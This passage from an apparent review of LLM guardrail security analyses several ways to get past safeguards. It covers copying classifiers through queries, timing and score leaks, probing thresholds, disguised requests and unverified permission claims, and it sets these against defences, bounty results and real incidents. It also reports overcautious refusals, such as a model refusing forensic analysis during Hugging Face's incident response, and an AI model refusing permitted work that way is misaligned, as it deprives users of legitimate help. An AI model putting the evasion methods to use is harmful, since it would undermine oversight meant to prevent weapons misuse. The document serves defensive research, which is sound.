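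According to the paper, the AUCs of 0.96 and 0.88 for ChatGPT measure how well the copy separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. This is different from separating the prompts ChatGPT blocks from those it allows, so a guardrail that had never seen ChatGPT's answers might also score well. At best, the figures indicate how well the copy would predict ChatGPT's decisions, and they do not measure how often a bypass would transfer.

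Another of the paper's measures suggests the copy was far from exact. Llama Guard gave the copy's answers to jailbreak prompts an average harm score of 0.201, compared with 0.025 for ChatGPT's answers.

#### A guardrail or the main model's refusals

It is also unclear what the researchers copied. They learned from the chat model's judgements, so the copy may reflect only what that model tends to refuse rather than how a separate guardrail behaves. The paper counts refusals that come from a model's own training as one type of guardrail, so this is less of a problem for its claims than for anyone who wants to know whether a separate classifier is at risk.

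An outsider would find it hard to tell a guardrail's block from the main model's refusal, because guardrails mostly flag the same requests that main models refuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this overlap on 647 harmful requests, with Gemma 4 31B as the main model. When the requests stated their aim plainly, Gemma answered 71 of them at least once in eight tries. The guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged about 49 of those 71 and about 524 of the 576 that Gemma never answered.

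If Qwen3Guard had been screening requests to Gemma, an outsider would have found about 625 of the 647 requests blocked, but Gemma would have refused all but about 49 of those without the guardrail. A copy that had learned only Gemma's refusals would have predicted the right outcome for about 92% of the requests. High agreement with a guarded system is therefore weak evidence that someone has copied its guardrail.

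An attacker who just wants to predict refusals may not care whether they have copied the guardrail or the main model. The difference matters to the defender because replacing the guardrail won't make a copy of the main model's refusals out of date. Researchers could find out which one was copied by using a system of their own, training one copy with the guardrail on and another with it off, then comparing the two on requests that only the guardrail blocks.

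### Closing the leaks

McKenzie and colleagues give developers specific advice on hiding the blocking stage and making replicas less useful. They did not test this advice, so it rests on reasoning and evidence from related problems.

#### Refusals that look the same

A guardrail that always returns the same sentence is easy to distinguish from a main model that words each refusal differently. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look similar whichever component is responsible, for instance by having the main model write a refusal whenever a classifier blocks something. The interface must also stop labelling the source of the refusal. Token counts could also reveal the source if a request that the main model never processed shows no output tokens.

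Some output classifiers check an answer as it appears. If the answer stops midway, an outsider can tell that the request got past the input check and that the main model began to comply, however the system words the refusal. The operator could hide this by holding back each answer until the check is complete, but every user would then wait longer.

Uniform refusals also disadvantage honest users by hiding whether a filter blocked their question. A toxicologist who knows that a filter blocked a question can ask for a review or rephrase it, and a company that builds on the model can direct the customer elsewhere. An operator could still record the reason for each refusal internally and share it with trusted customers.

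#### Response times that reveal less

An input guardrail can block a request long before the main model would finish an answer, so a very fast refusal suggests that the input guardrail blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. The invented times below assume that the main model takes 2 seconds to write a refusal and 12 seconds to write a full answer.

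| What happens to the request | Refusal time if the system stops at the first block | Refusal time if every stage runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail blocks it, and the main model would have refused | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Input guardrail blocks it, but the main model would have answered | 0.2 s | 12 s |
| Only the main model refuses | 2 s | 2 s |
| Output guardrail blocks the finished answer | 12 s | 12 s |

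Running every stage hides whether the input or the output guardrail blocked the request. But a refusal after 12 seconds still shows that the main model was willing to answer and that a guardrail stopped it. To hide this too, the operator would have to send all refusals after the same delay, or at least use a delay that doesn't depend on which stage blocked the request.

If a guardrail blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests, running the main model on them anyway adds about 0.1% to the computing bill. The bigger drawback is the delay for honest users whose requests the guardrail blocks by mistake.

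Random delays are a weaker solution because an attacker can average them out. If the delays typically vary by 1 second, the average over 100 requests varies by only about 0.1 seconds, so a half-second difference between two stages becomes visible again.

Research on a different timing leak offers a way to measure how much response times reveal. LLM servers cache the results of recent computation, so a fast response can reveal that someone recently sent the same text. *Isonomy* (2026) uses a number, ε, to measure how much an observer can learn from one response time. If the text is equally likely to have been sent recently or not, the observer can guess which is true with a probability of at most (1 + ε)/2. That limit is 50% when ε is 0 and 60% when ε is 0.2.

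Even a small ε could be a problem for a guardrail, because an attacker can repeat a request and will usually get the same verdict. If guesses based on single response times were independent and 60% accurate, a majority vote over 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. In the cache setting, by contrast, an observer's first query changes the cache and spoils later measurements.

The defender also has to check the timing of the whole response. *Mirage* (2026) reports that, on a server without defences, an attacker could infer the state of the cache from the gaps between tokens with an AUC of 0.90 (0.5 would mean no leak), and from the full timing record with an AUC of 0.99.

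Cascades may also leak information through timing. If the second classifier slows an answer, an attacker could learn that the first stage found the exchange suspicious, even though the system allowed the request. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that optimisations can leak information when their timing depends on the input. None of these studies measured the effect in a guardrail cascade. An operator could avoid the leak by running the second classifier alongside the main model without delaying the answer.

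#### No exposed scores

People who use a chatbot don't need to see the guardrail's score, so the operator can leave it out. Rounding the score is less effective at preventing copying. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded scores to four or five decimal places, copying worked as well as it did without rounding. Rounding to two or three decimal places made the copies worse, but still much better than copies based on verdicts alone.

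The choice is harder for a company that sells moderation as a service, because its customers may want scores to set their own thresholds. If the company instead returns only a verdict at a threshold the customer picks, a customer who can change the threshold freely can find the score of any text to within a thousandth in ten queries, by halving the range each time. To prevent this, the company would have to limit how often customers can change the threshold.

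Another option is to distort the scores. *ADS-C* (2026) lists several defences that alter the probabilities a classifier returns. They make copying harder, because an attacker can copy a classifier most effectively when they see all its probabilities. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes versions that alter only the answers to unusual queries, to preserve accuracy for legitimate customers. These versions have to recognise unusual queries, and a customer with an unusual but legitimate need would get worse scores.

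Returning only verdicts makes copying a guardrail harder but does not prevent it, because the attacker still gets one yes or no per query. It therefore works best alongside query limits. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* also suggests changing the guardrail's policies so that copies go out of date, but does not test this. For a linear guardrail, a small update would leave the old copy's weights closely aligned with the new ones, so the defender would have to change the guardrail substantially.

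#### Private training data

McKenzie and colleagues suggest using private training data and starting from a base model that is not public, though the latter is mainly an option for companies that train their own LLMs. Public data can help outsiders. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports a weakness shared by guardrails from different developers, which the researchers found with the help of a public training set.

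Training on private data can't remove weaknesses that guardrails share for reasons other than common training data. Karne tested seven guardrails and probes from different sources, and all treated explicit wording as a sign of harm. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both systems missed the same requests more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. A developer who collects private examples of openly harmful requests would probably train a new guardrail to rely on explicit wording too. To avoid this, the data would need to differ in ways that affect the guardrail's mistakes, and keeping it secret doesn't ensure that.

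#### No public relatives

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers not to give outsiders access to a deployed guardrail or its close relatives, whether by publishing weights or offering a moderation service. The Aegis results support this advice indirectly, because they show that a guardrail can keep recognisable behaviour after further training. They don't show that bypasses for the original guardrail also work on the further-trained version. The evidence for that comes from other kinds of model, where attacks transferred best between near-copies.

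An operator who has fine-tuned Llama Guard can't follow this advice, since the parent model is already public. The operator can keep its own version private but should assume that attackers have a good replica of it. A company that wants to publish one guardrail and deploy another could train the two from different base models and on different data. Publishing a smaller version of the deployed guardrail would be riskier.

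### Open and secret guardrails

The advice to keep guardrails private conflicts with a long tradition in security. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many engineers distrust any defence that needs more secrecy than this, because secrets leak and outsiders can't find mistakes in a design they can't see.

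Public guardrails have made much outside testing possible. The tests by Bassani and Sanchez and by Young used models that anyone could download. Karne also retrained one, Qwen3Guard, which an outsider could not have done if its weights were secret. Before retraining, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, Qwen3Guard caught only 24% of the harmful requests that the main model would answer. Training it on several wordings of each harmful request raised this to 98% but caused more false alarms on harmless text. A version also trained on matching harmless requests caught 89%, and the improvement carried over to other test sets.

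Secrecy has also failed in practice. Tramèr and colleagues studied services meant to hide models from the customers who queried them, and copied models from both services they attacked. When a guardrail is secret, the public also has to rely on the developer's own figures, such as the low false-positive rates that Anthropic reports.

Strong evidence shows that access to the weights helps attackers. Bassani and Sanchez needed public weights for the gradient search that got nearly all harmful prompts past the guardrails. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* found poor transfer between models. Although that result concerned false alarms, it also suggests that access to the exact model can help an attacker far more than access to another model that does the same task.

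The comparison with encryption also has limits. A cipher's key is short and random, and its owner can replace it in moments if it leaks. Every verdict from a guardrail reveals a little about the weights that determine its mistakes, and replacing those weights means training and testing a new model. Some ciphers have withstood decades of public attack, but no guardrail has yet done so. Openness therefore helps attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only if someone finds a weakness, knows how to fix it and gets operators to install the new version.

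None of these studies compares an open guardrail with a secret but otherwise similar one over time, so they can't show which approach leads to fewer successful attacks. The case for keeping a deployed guardrail's weights private is still fairly strong, provided its developer doesn't treat secrecy as a substitute for robustness. The developer can give independent testers confidential access to the weights and judge the guardrail by how well it withstands their attacks.

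Developers can also publish a separate guardrail for research. Outsiders could then discover general weaknesses and ways to fix them, as Karne did, without having the deployed model. But if a weakness is general enough for the developer to learn something about the deployed guardrail from it, attackers may be able to exploit it there too.

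## Red-teaming and incidents in deployed systems

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Testers of a guardrail in commercial use have to beat the whole system, usually see only its replies, and can adapt their attacks for many hours. Anthropic has published counts from four such tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, along with each version's running cost and refusal rate.

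### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on artificial conversations that it generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a Chemical Weapons Convention category that includes nerve agents.

Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts worked on the unguarded model and 4.4% worked with the classifiers in place, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An attacker who made 16 independent attempts would still have an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic was more concerned about universal jailbreaks, and one was discovered through a bounty programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.

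The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues say that both effects made the system less practical to deploy.

### A cheaper system in 2026

Further testing found two kinds of attack that the 2025 design tended to miss. One scattered the harmful request through harmless material, and the other disguised the answer. The exchange classifier helps with both. For example, a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the main model starts to answer it. Anthropic didn't need to train a new kind of model for this, because its existing input classifier worked well when researchers also gave it the answer.

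To reduce the compute needed to run the exchange classifier, Anthropic put a smaller model in front of it. Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 100 units of compute. A model a third of its size takes about 33 units on the same traffic. If the smaller model forwards 10% of exchanges to the larger classifier, that adds another 10 units, for a total of 43. The smaller model then accounts for 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

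Replacing the smaller model with a linear probe removes nearly all of that 77%. The probe uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls from 43 to about 5.5. Anthropic says the finished system adds about 1% to computation.

#### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A probe has to score an answer while the main model is still writing it, but each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because half of the examples that contain it are labelled harmful.

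Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the probe's raw score (its value before the logistic function) over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not block an answer. Then they weighted the error at each position t by

exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening therefore has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

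A probe that used every layer of the main model let through about 1.4% of the recorded attacks, fewer than probes that used only some layers did. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Researchers and students are the users most likely to be affected by these false positives.

### How the bounties worked

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, helped Anthropic organise the tests. Participants had to find a single method of getting a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An LLM graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call a method that worked on at least six of the eight questions a *high-risk vulnerability*.

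The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum, shifted money towards methods that worked on more questions, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their grading lists for practice.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Methods that answered all eight | Relative running cost | Production traffic refused |
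|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In the rebuilt 2025 design, the four methods that got answers to every question took a self-reported average of 27 hours each, and the one that got past the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

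#### Refusals

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. But a rebuilt version of the original system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its clearest advantage over them is its lower cost.

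#### Robustness

The vulnerability counts are small enough for chance to affect the comparisons. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in its comparison with the 2025 design. If the two were equally robust, it would be expected to have three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities, and it would have two or fewer about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. If the newer systems and the 2025 design were equally robust, a gap that large in the newer systems' favour would occur a little under 5% of the time.

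That calculation treats every query as equally dangerous, which favors the classifier. Participants sent the final system about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably quick variations. If they had doubled their total by adding careless queries, the rate per million would have halved without any improvement in the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose requests the classifiers rarely refused, reasoning that they were probably using the free access for something else, but this can't separate careful testers from careless ones.

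The rate also measures how often testers discovered a method, not how often it works once discovered. An attacker who finds or buys a universal jailbreak can reuse it on many questions.

#### Who didn't take part

The bounty recorded no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name the experts. Elsewhere they thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions.

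A bounty may turn up nothing because it didn't attract the people who could find something. Low pay may be part of the reason. Even if paid in full, the $35,000 reward for the final system would have come to about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours participants spent on it. Specialists in this kind of work can earn far more than that in guaranteed pay.

The absence of a universal jailbreak after 1,736 hours also does not rule out a fairly high discovery rate. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials without a success, gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours, or roughly one week of full-time work by fifteen people. This limit applies only to testers like those who took part, and experts with automated tools might need much less time.

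### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguises make models less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing in the first case and about 15% in the second.

A loss of that size could be serious for someone following a long laboratory procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the rest. But neither attack used answers that make sense only alongside the question, the kind the exchange classifier catches best. An attack on the newer systems might cause a larger or smaller loss than these two did.

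Evidence from government testers suggests that a skilled attacker can avoid most of the loss of capability that jailbreaking a model can cause. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that its testers' universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have provided it. Defenders probably shouldn't rely on this loss as a layer of protection, though it helps when it occurs.

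### How long government testers need

AISI, a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tried to break. It therefore compares systems by how long its experts took to find each jailbreak. Davies (2025) gave further comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
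|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a large improvement. The experts broke the older system with an existing public attack, but had to develop a new one for the later system. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

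The second row shows how narrow such improvements can be. A developer may train a separate classifier only for biological weapons, leaving the model's own refusals as the main safeguard for other forbidden subjects. AISI also found that some categories of misuse overlap less with legitimate use, which may make them easier to block without inconveniencing honest users.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its guardrail has not improved with it.

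Davies calls time a rough metric. Finding a jailbreak depends on luck, so if each figure comes from one search, chance alone could produce large differences. If experts had the same small chance of success in every minute they worked, the times for two searches against equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 10 or more about 18% of the time, and by 40 or more about 5% of the time. The 40-fold improvement is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but the tenfold gap between developers could more easily be due to chance.

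The hours also leave out the two years the team had spent learning to break such systems. They are a poor guide to how long someone without that experience would need, or how long AISI itself would need with different methods. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method with only black-box access had succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively and triggered a great many flags, on accounts exempt from bans.

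A test on an exempt account can prove that a classifier fails, but it can't show whether the operator's logging, bans and batch-level monitoring would have stopped the attacker first. AISI published its times without naming the systems, so customers can't use them to choose between products.

### What developers claim

Developers usually describe their safeguards in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. Davies warns that a model can look very robust in its card even though people post harmful answers from it online within days. The card can still be accurate if its results cover biological weapons and the posts concern something else. To interpret the robustness results, a reader needs to know which categories of request they cover, who attacked the system, and for how long.

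System cards also show that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their first-stage classifiers differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a model that uses more compute then judges it. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges directly. To evade a topic filter, an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose, which is presumably harder, but the filter also sends all harmless biology questions to the second stage.

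The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes threat modelling for biological and chemical weapons, an analysis of who might misuse the model and how. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented blocking safeguards as one part of "defense in depth", along with alignment, sandboxing and monitoring. Combining these layers is sensible, but listing them doesn't show how often the same input gets past all of them.

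When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that days later the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a possible jailbreak.

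Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The evidence supports the claim about perfect resistance, since AISI has broken every system it has tested. Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic's bounty results can't settle that question, because the bounties rewarded methods for how many of the eight weapons questions they got the model to answer.

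The same model's strictness can also affect harmless questions. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to a less capable model, according to the newsletter's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The question worked normally a few days later. One anecdote can't establish the overall false-positive rate, but even if that rate is low, there can be many errors on questions about biology.

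### A copied email filter

In 2019, well before chatbots had guardrails, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's commercial email filter by copying part of it. The filter wrote scores into email headers, and the researchers collected enough of these scores to train a copy. They then studied the copy to learn what kind of email would score well.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* repeats the account in ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that account, the researchers used what they had learned to get past the live system. The record classes the case as an exercise, so it shows that the approach can work on a product in use but does not show that criminals adopted it.

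Proofpoint thought the danger was small. After NIST listed the weakness in a public database of security flaws, Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gave it a severity of 3.7 out of 10. The company made several arguments:

- The copied score was an intermediate one, which the product did not use directly to block spam.
- The engine in question detected only spam, and other parts of the product dealt with viruses and malware.
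- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

The last argument is the most persuasive, because one copy can't match a filter that behaves differently for every recipient. Frequent updates help less if each one changes little, and an intermediate score can be useful to an attacker whenever the final verdict depends on it. Public accounts are also inconsistent about whether the score is only intermediate. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an overall score that determines whether the system labels an email as spam. Proofpoint did not say how many of the researchers' emails would have got past the full product.

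Proofpoint put the scores in email headers for its customers' benefit, but the customers' own mail servers passed them to outsiders. When someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the server could send back an automatic reply with the score still in the header. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to such addresses earlier, and said they could also remove the header, which the filter did not need.

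### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Red-teaming tests a guardrail in operation. Cunningham and colleagues found during their tests that bugs in the surrounding software could work as effective jailbreaks, and they warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if misconfigured.

Anthropic later disclosed a large example of this on the platforms where contractors rate its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology classifiers on those platforms for 11 months from May 2025. It also switched off the record of their alerts, so nobody noticed. About 50,000 contractors had access, and many of the firms that recruited them did not vet people well enough to exclude even an unsophisticated bad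 actor.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search all the exchanges for dangerous biology, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Reviewers read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate purposes.

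This is fairly reassuring, but a model that searches old conversations can miss a disguised request for the same reasons that a guardrail can. Contractors who assumed the classifiers were on might have disguised their requests, though anyone who knew they were off would have had no need to. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems probably exist, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible.

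Bounties and government tests of the classifiers would not have revealed this gap, because testers attack the version of the system that the company gives them. An operator can check for it by regularly sending known harmful requests through every route to the model and confirming that each one triggers an alert.

### Records that attackers left behind

Unlike tests, prompt logs record what some attackers actually did. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs from attackers' own computers, including sessions with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

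Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that attackers usually claimed to own the equipment or have permission, and the model accepted this without proof. It reports no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Some attackers also spread risky work over several sessions, which a guardrail that judges one exchange at a time may miss.

In one case, someone with little programming knowledge wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object when it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already produced a basic version. Another attacker gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. Skill still made a large difference, as novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve while experienced attackers built effective ones.

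These findings are discouraging for safeguards in general, but they reveal little about guardrail classifiers. Talos uses "guardrails" for anything that makes a model decline a request, including its training, and it is unclear from the logs whether a separate classifier was present. The cases also concern hacking and fraud. A claim of permission is often true in security work, because a professional tester may ask for exactly what a criminal asks for, but it should carry much less weight in a request for nerve-agent synthesis.

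The logs are also a skewed sample. People who leave their files exposed are probably more careless than average, and careful attackers may use better disguises that nobody has recovered. Attackers stopped by a guardrail at the first attempt might have left little to analyse. Talos can therefore show that plain claims often worked for these attackers, but not how often such claims fail or what share of all attempts they make up.

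A company's own logs have a different bias, because they highlight the misuse the company noticed. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a report in which Anthropic listed cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The research could also have led to vaccines, but Anthropic was concerned partly because the work would take place at a military institute. A classifier that checks only for dangerous technical detail would not take the military setting into account.

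Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new rather than typical. They include no attacks that its systems failed to detect. The list gives neither the number of undetected attacks nor the total number of attempts, so nobody can use it to calculate an attack success rate for real users.

Logs of misuse also leave out the harm that guardrails do to defenders. In July 2026, the commercial LLM that Hugging Face relied on delayed the company's response to a break-in by refusing to analyse the forensic data, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Evidence of an attack contains malicious code and commands, so a guardrail can easily misclassify an investigator's request as an attack. An operator who counts only blocked requests would record that refusal as a success.

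## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

A defender can train a guardrail to resist attacks, run a second guardrail beside it, run the guardrail on altered copies of each message and take a vote, or watch accounts for signs of an attack in progress. Each defence has drawbacks, usually that it blocks more harmless requests or needs more computation. Adaptive tests show how much protection it adds.

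### Training on attacks

In *adversarial training*, the developer adds correctly labelled attacks to the guardrail's training data. The guardrail should then recognise those attacks and others like them.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) favoured the defender by training Llama Guard 3 8B on a fifth of their attack prompts and testing it on others from the same source. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreaks, and from 0.60 to 0.76 for harmful tasks that the attacker had split into innocent-looking questions. Even after this training, if given one harmful and one harmless example from the split-task test, the classifier would rank the harmless one as more harmful about a quarter of the time.

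Kanwat (2026), an independent researcher, reports a more detailed test in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. Most guardrails receive the text they judge in the same stream as the developer's instructions. An attacker can exploit this to make the guardrail judge a harmless passage and overlook the harmful request beside it.

Kanwat trained Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guardrail from Mistral, on some families of this attack and tested it on others. The results include only harmful requests that the guardrail flagged in their unaltered form.

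| Defence | Attacked inputs that got through | Harmless structured documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| Blocking suspicious formatting | 23.2% | 58.6% |
| Scoring each part separately | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Training (two runs) | 0.8% and 1.6% | 5.0% |

The structured documents included forms, chat logs and FAQs, which a guardrail could easily misclassify as this kind of attack.

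The two defences that needed no training relied on a fixed list of formatting patterns. Nearly all their failures came from two attack families whose formatting was not on the list. A longer list would have caught both, so the 23% mainly reflects how well Kanwat's list covered the attacker's formatting.

#### How the training worked

Kanwat generated the training attacks and so knew where each part of the text began and ended. The original guardrail scored the whole text and then each part alone, and the new guardrail learned to match the highest of these scores:

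target = max(score of the whole text, highest score of any part)

Suppose the harmful request scores 0.97 alone, the harmless passage scores 0.01, and the attack lowers the whole text's score to 0.02. The training target for the whole text is 0.97. For an ordinary message, the target is the original guardrail's score, so training should leave its other verdicts roughly unchanged.

Training used 16,250 examples and took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. The finished guardrail doesn't have to divide messages into parts, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

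Kanwat also tried training the guardrail to match its score for the original item without the attacker's additions. This stopped the attack almost as well, but the guardrail flagged only 0.8% of harmless texts to which someone had added harmful material. Testing only the original attack would have missed this new weakness. Conventional adversarial training, which uses a label of harmful or harmless, produced a guardrail that flagged about 8% of these texts, while the one trained on the highest score flagged at least 95%.

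The main method lowered Shieldstral's AUC only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. After training, the guardrail flagged 5.2% to 5.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, down from 5.9%. The test was too small to rule out a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Training did not help the guardrail catch the 53% of harmful test prompts that the original version missed without any attack.

The same training may cause more false alarms on other guardrails. On Llama Guard 3 1B, it cut the attack success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless texts with similar formatting that were flagged from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat could not explain the difference between guardrails.

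#### What survived the adaptive tests

Kanwat then attacked the trained guardrail directly, using 50 harmful requests. One version of the guardrail also had boundary markers, which are special tokens that users cannot type and that mark where the user's text begins and ends.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Original guardrail | Trained | Trained, with boundary markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
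| 684 prepared variants | Verdicts | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search of up to 300 queries | Scores | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Gradient search | Weights | Not reported | 20 of 20 | Not tested |

Training protected the guardrail against variants that Kanwat could list in advance, but not against a search that used the guardrail's scores or gradients. In 34 of its 47 successes, the search used a text layout found in less than 2% of the training attacks and in none of the test attacks from unseen families. The unseen families were therefore new in some respects but shared a basic layout with the training data.

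On 26 of the 47 requests, the search also succeeded without exploiting this weakness, so about half of the remaining problem was a more general fragility. The boundary markers seem to have helped, but each version in that comparison was trained only once, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

An attacker who tries prepared variants needs to see only the guardrail's verdicts, so the 8% success rate (4 of 50) is the closest of these figures to what an outsider could achieve against a service that hides its scores. Kanwat did not test a search that learns from verdicts, and such a search might do better. An attacker with a good replica of the guardrail can also read the replica's scores, and Kanwat has published the trained guardrail.

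The results are also limited to pass rates, because no main model answered the requests. Kanwat fixed many predictions in advance but reports designing part of the test on unseen families after seeing early results. This makes the fall from 75% to about 1% slightly weaker evidence than if the whole test had been planned beforehand, though the late design is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

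#### Training after release

A developer can keep retraining a guardrail as new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that learns from failures found in production traffic, with people confirming some of them. The paper argues that this works better than adding rules, because a new kind of attack matches none of the existing rules, and better than storing past attacks, because the system can store an attack only after encountering it.

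Retraining shares part of that last problem, since a guardrail can learn only from failures that someone has noticed. An attack prepared on a replica doesn't appear in the target's traffic until the attacker uses it, so it may succeed before anyone can notice it.

Developers should also report how each improvement affects ordinary tasks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does this for a detector of planted instructions by plotting attack success against the share of ordinary tasks that an AI agent completes, under both fixed and adaptive attacks. An operator can then see whether attacks succeed less often because the detector is better at spotting them or because it interferes with more of the agent's work.

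### Combining dissimilar classifiers

An operator can run two guardrails and block anything that either one flags. If each misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% (10% × 10%) when their errors are independent, but still misses 10% when they miss exactly the same attacks.

The general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to guardrails, is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

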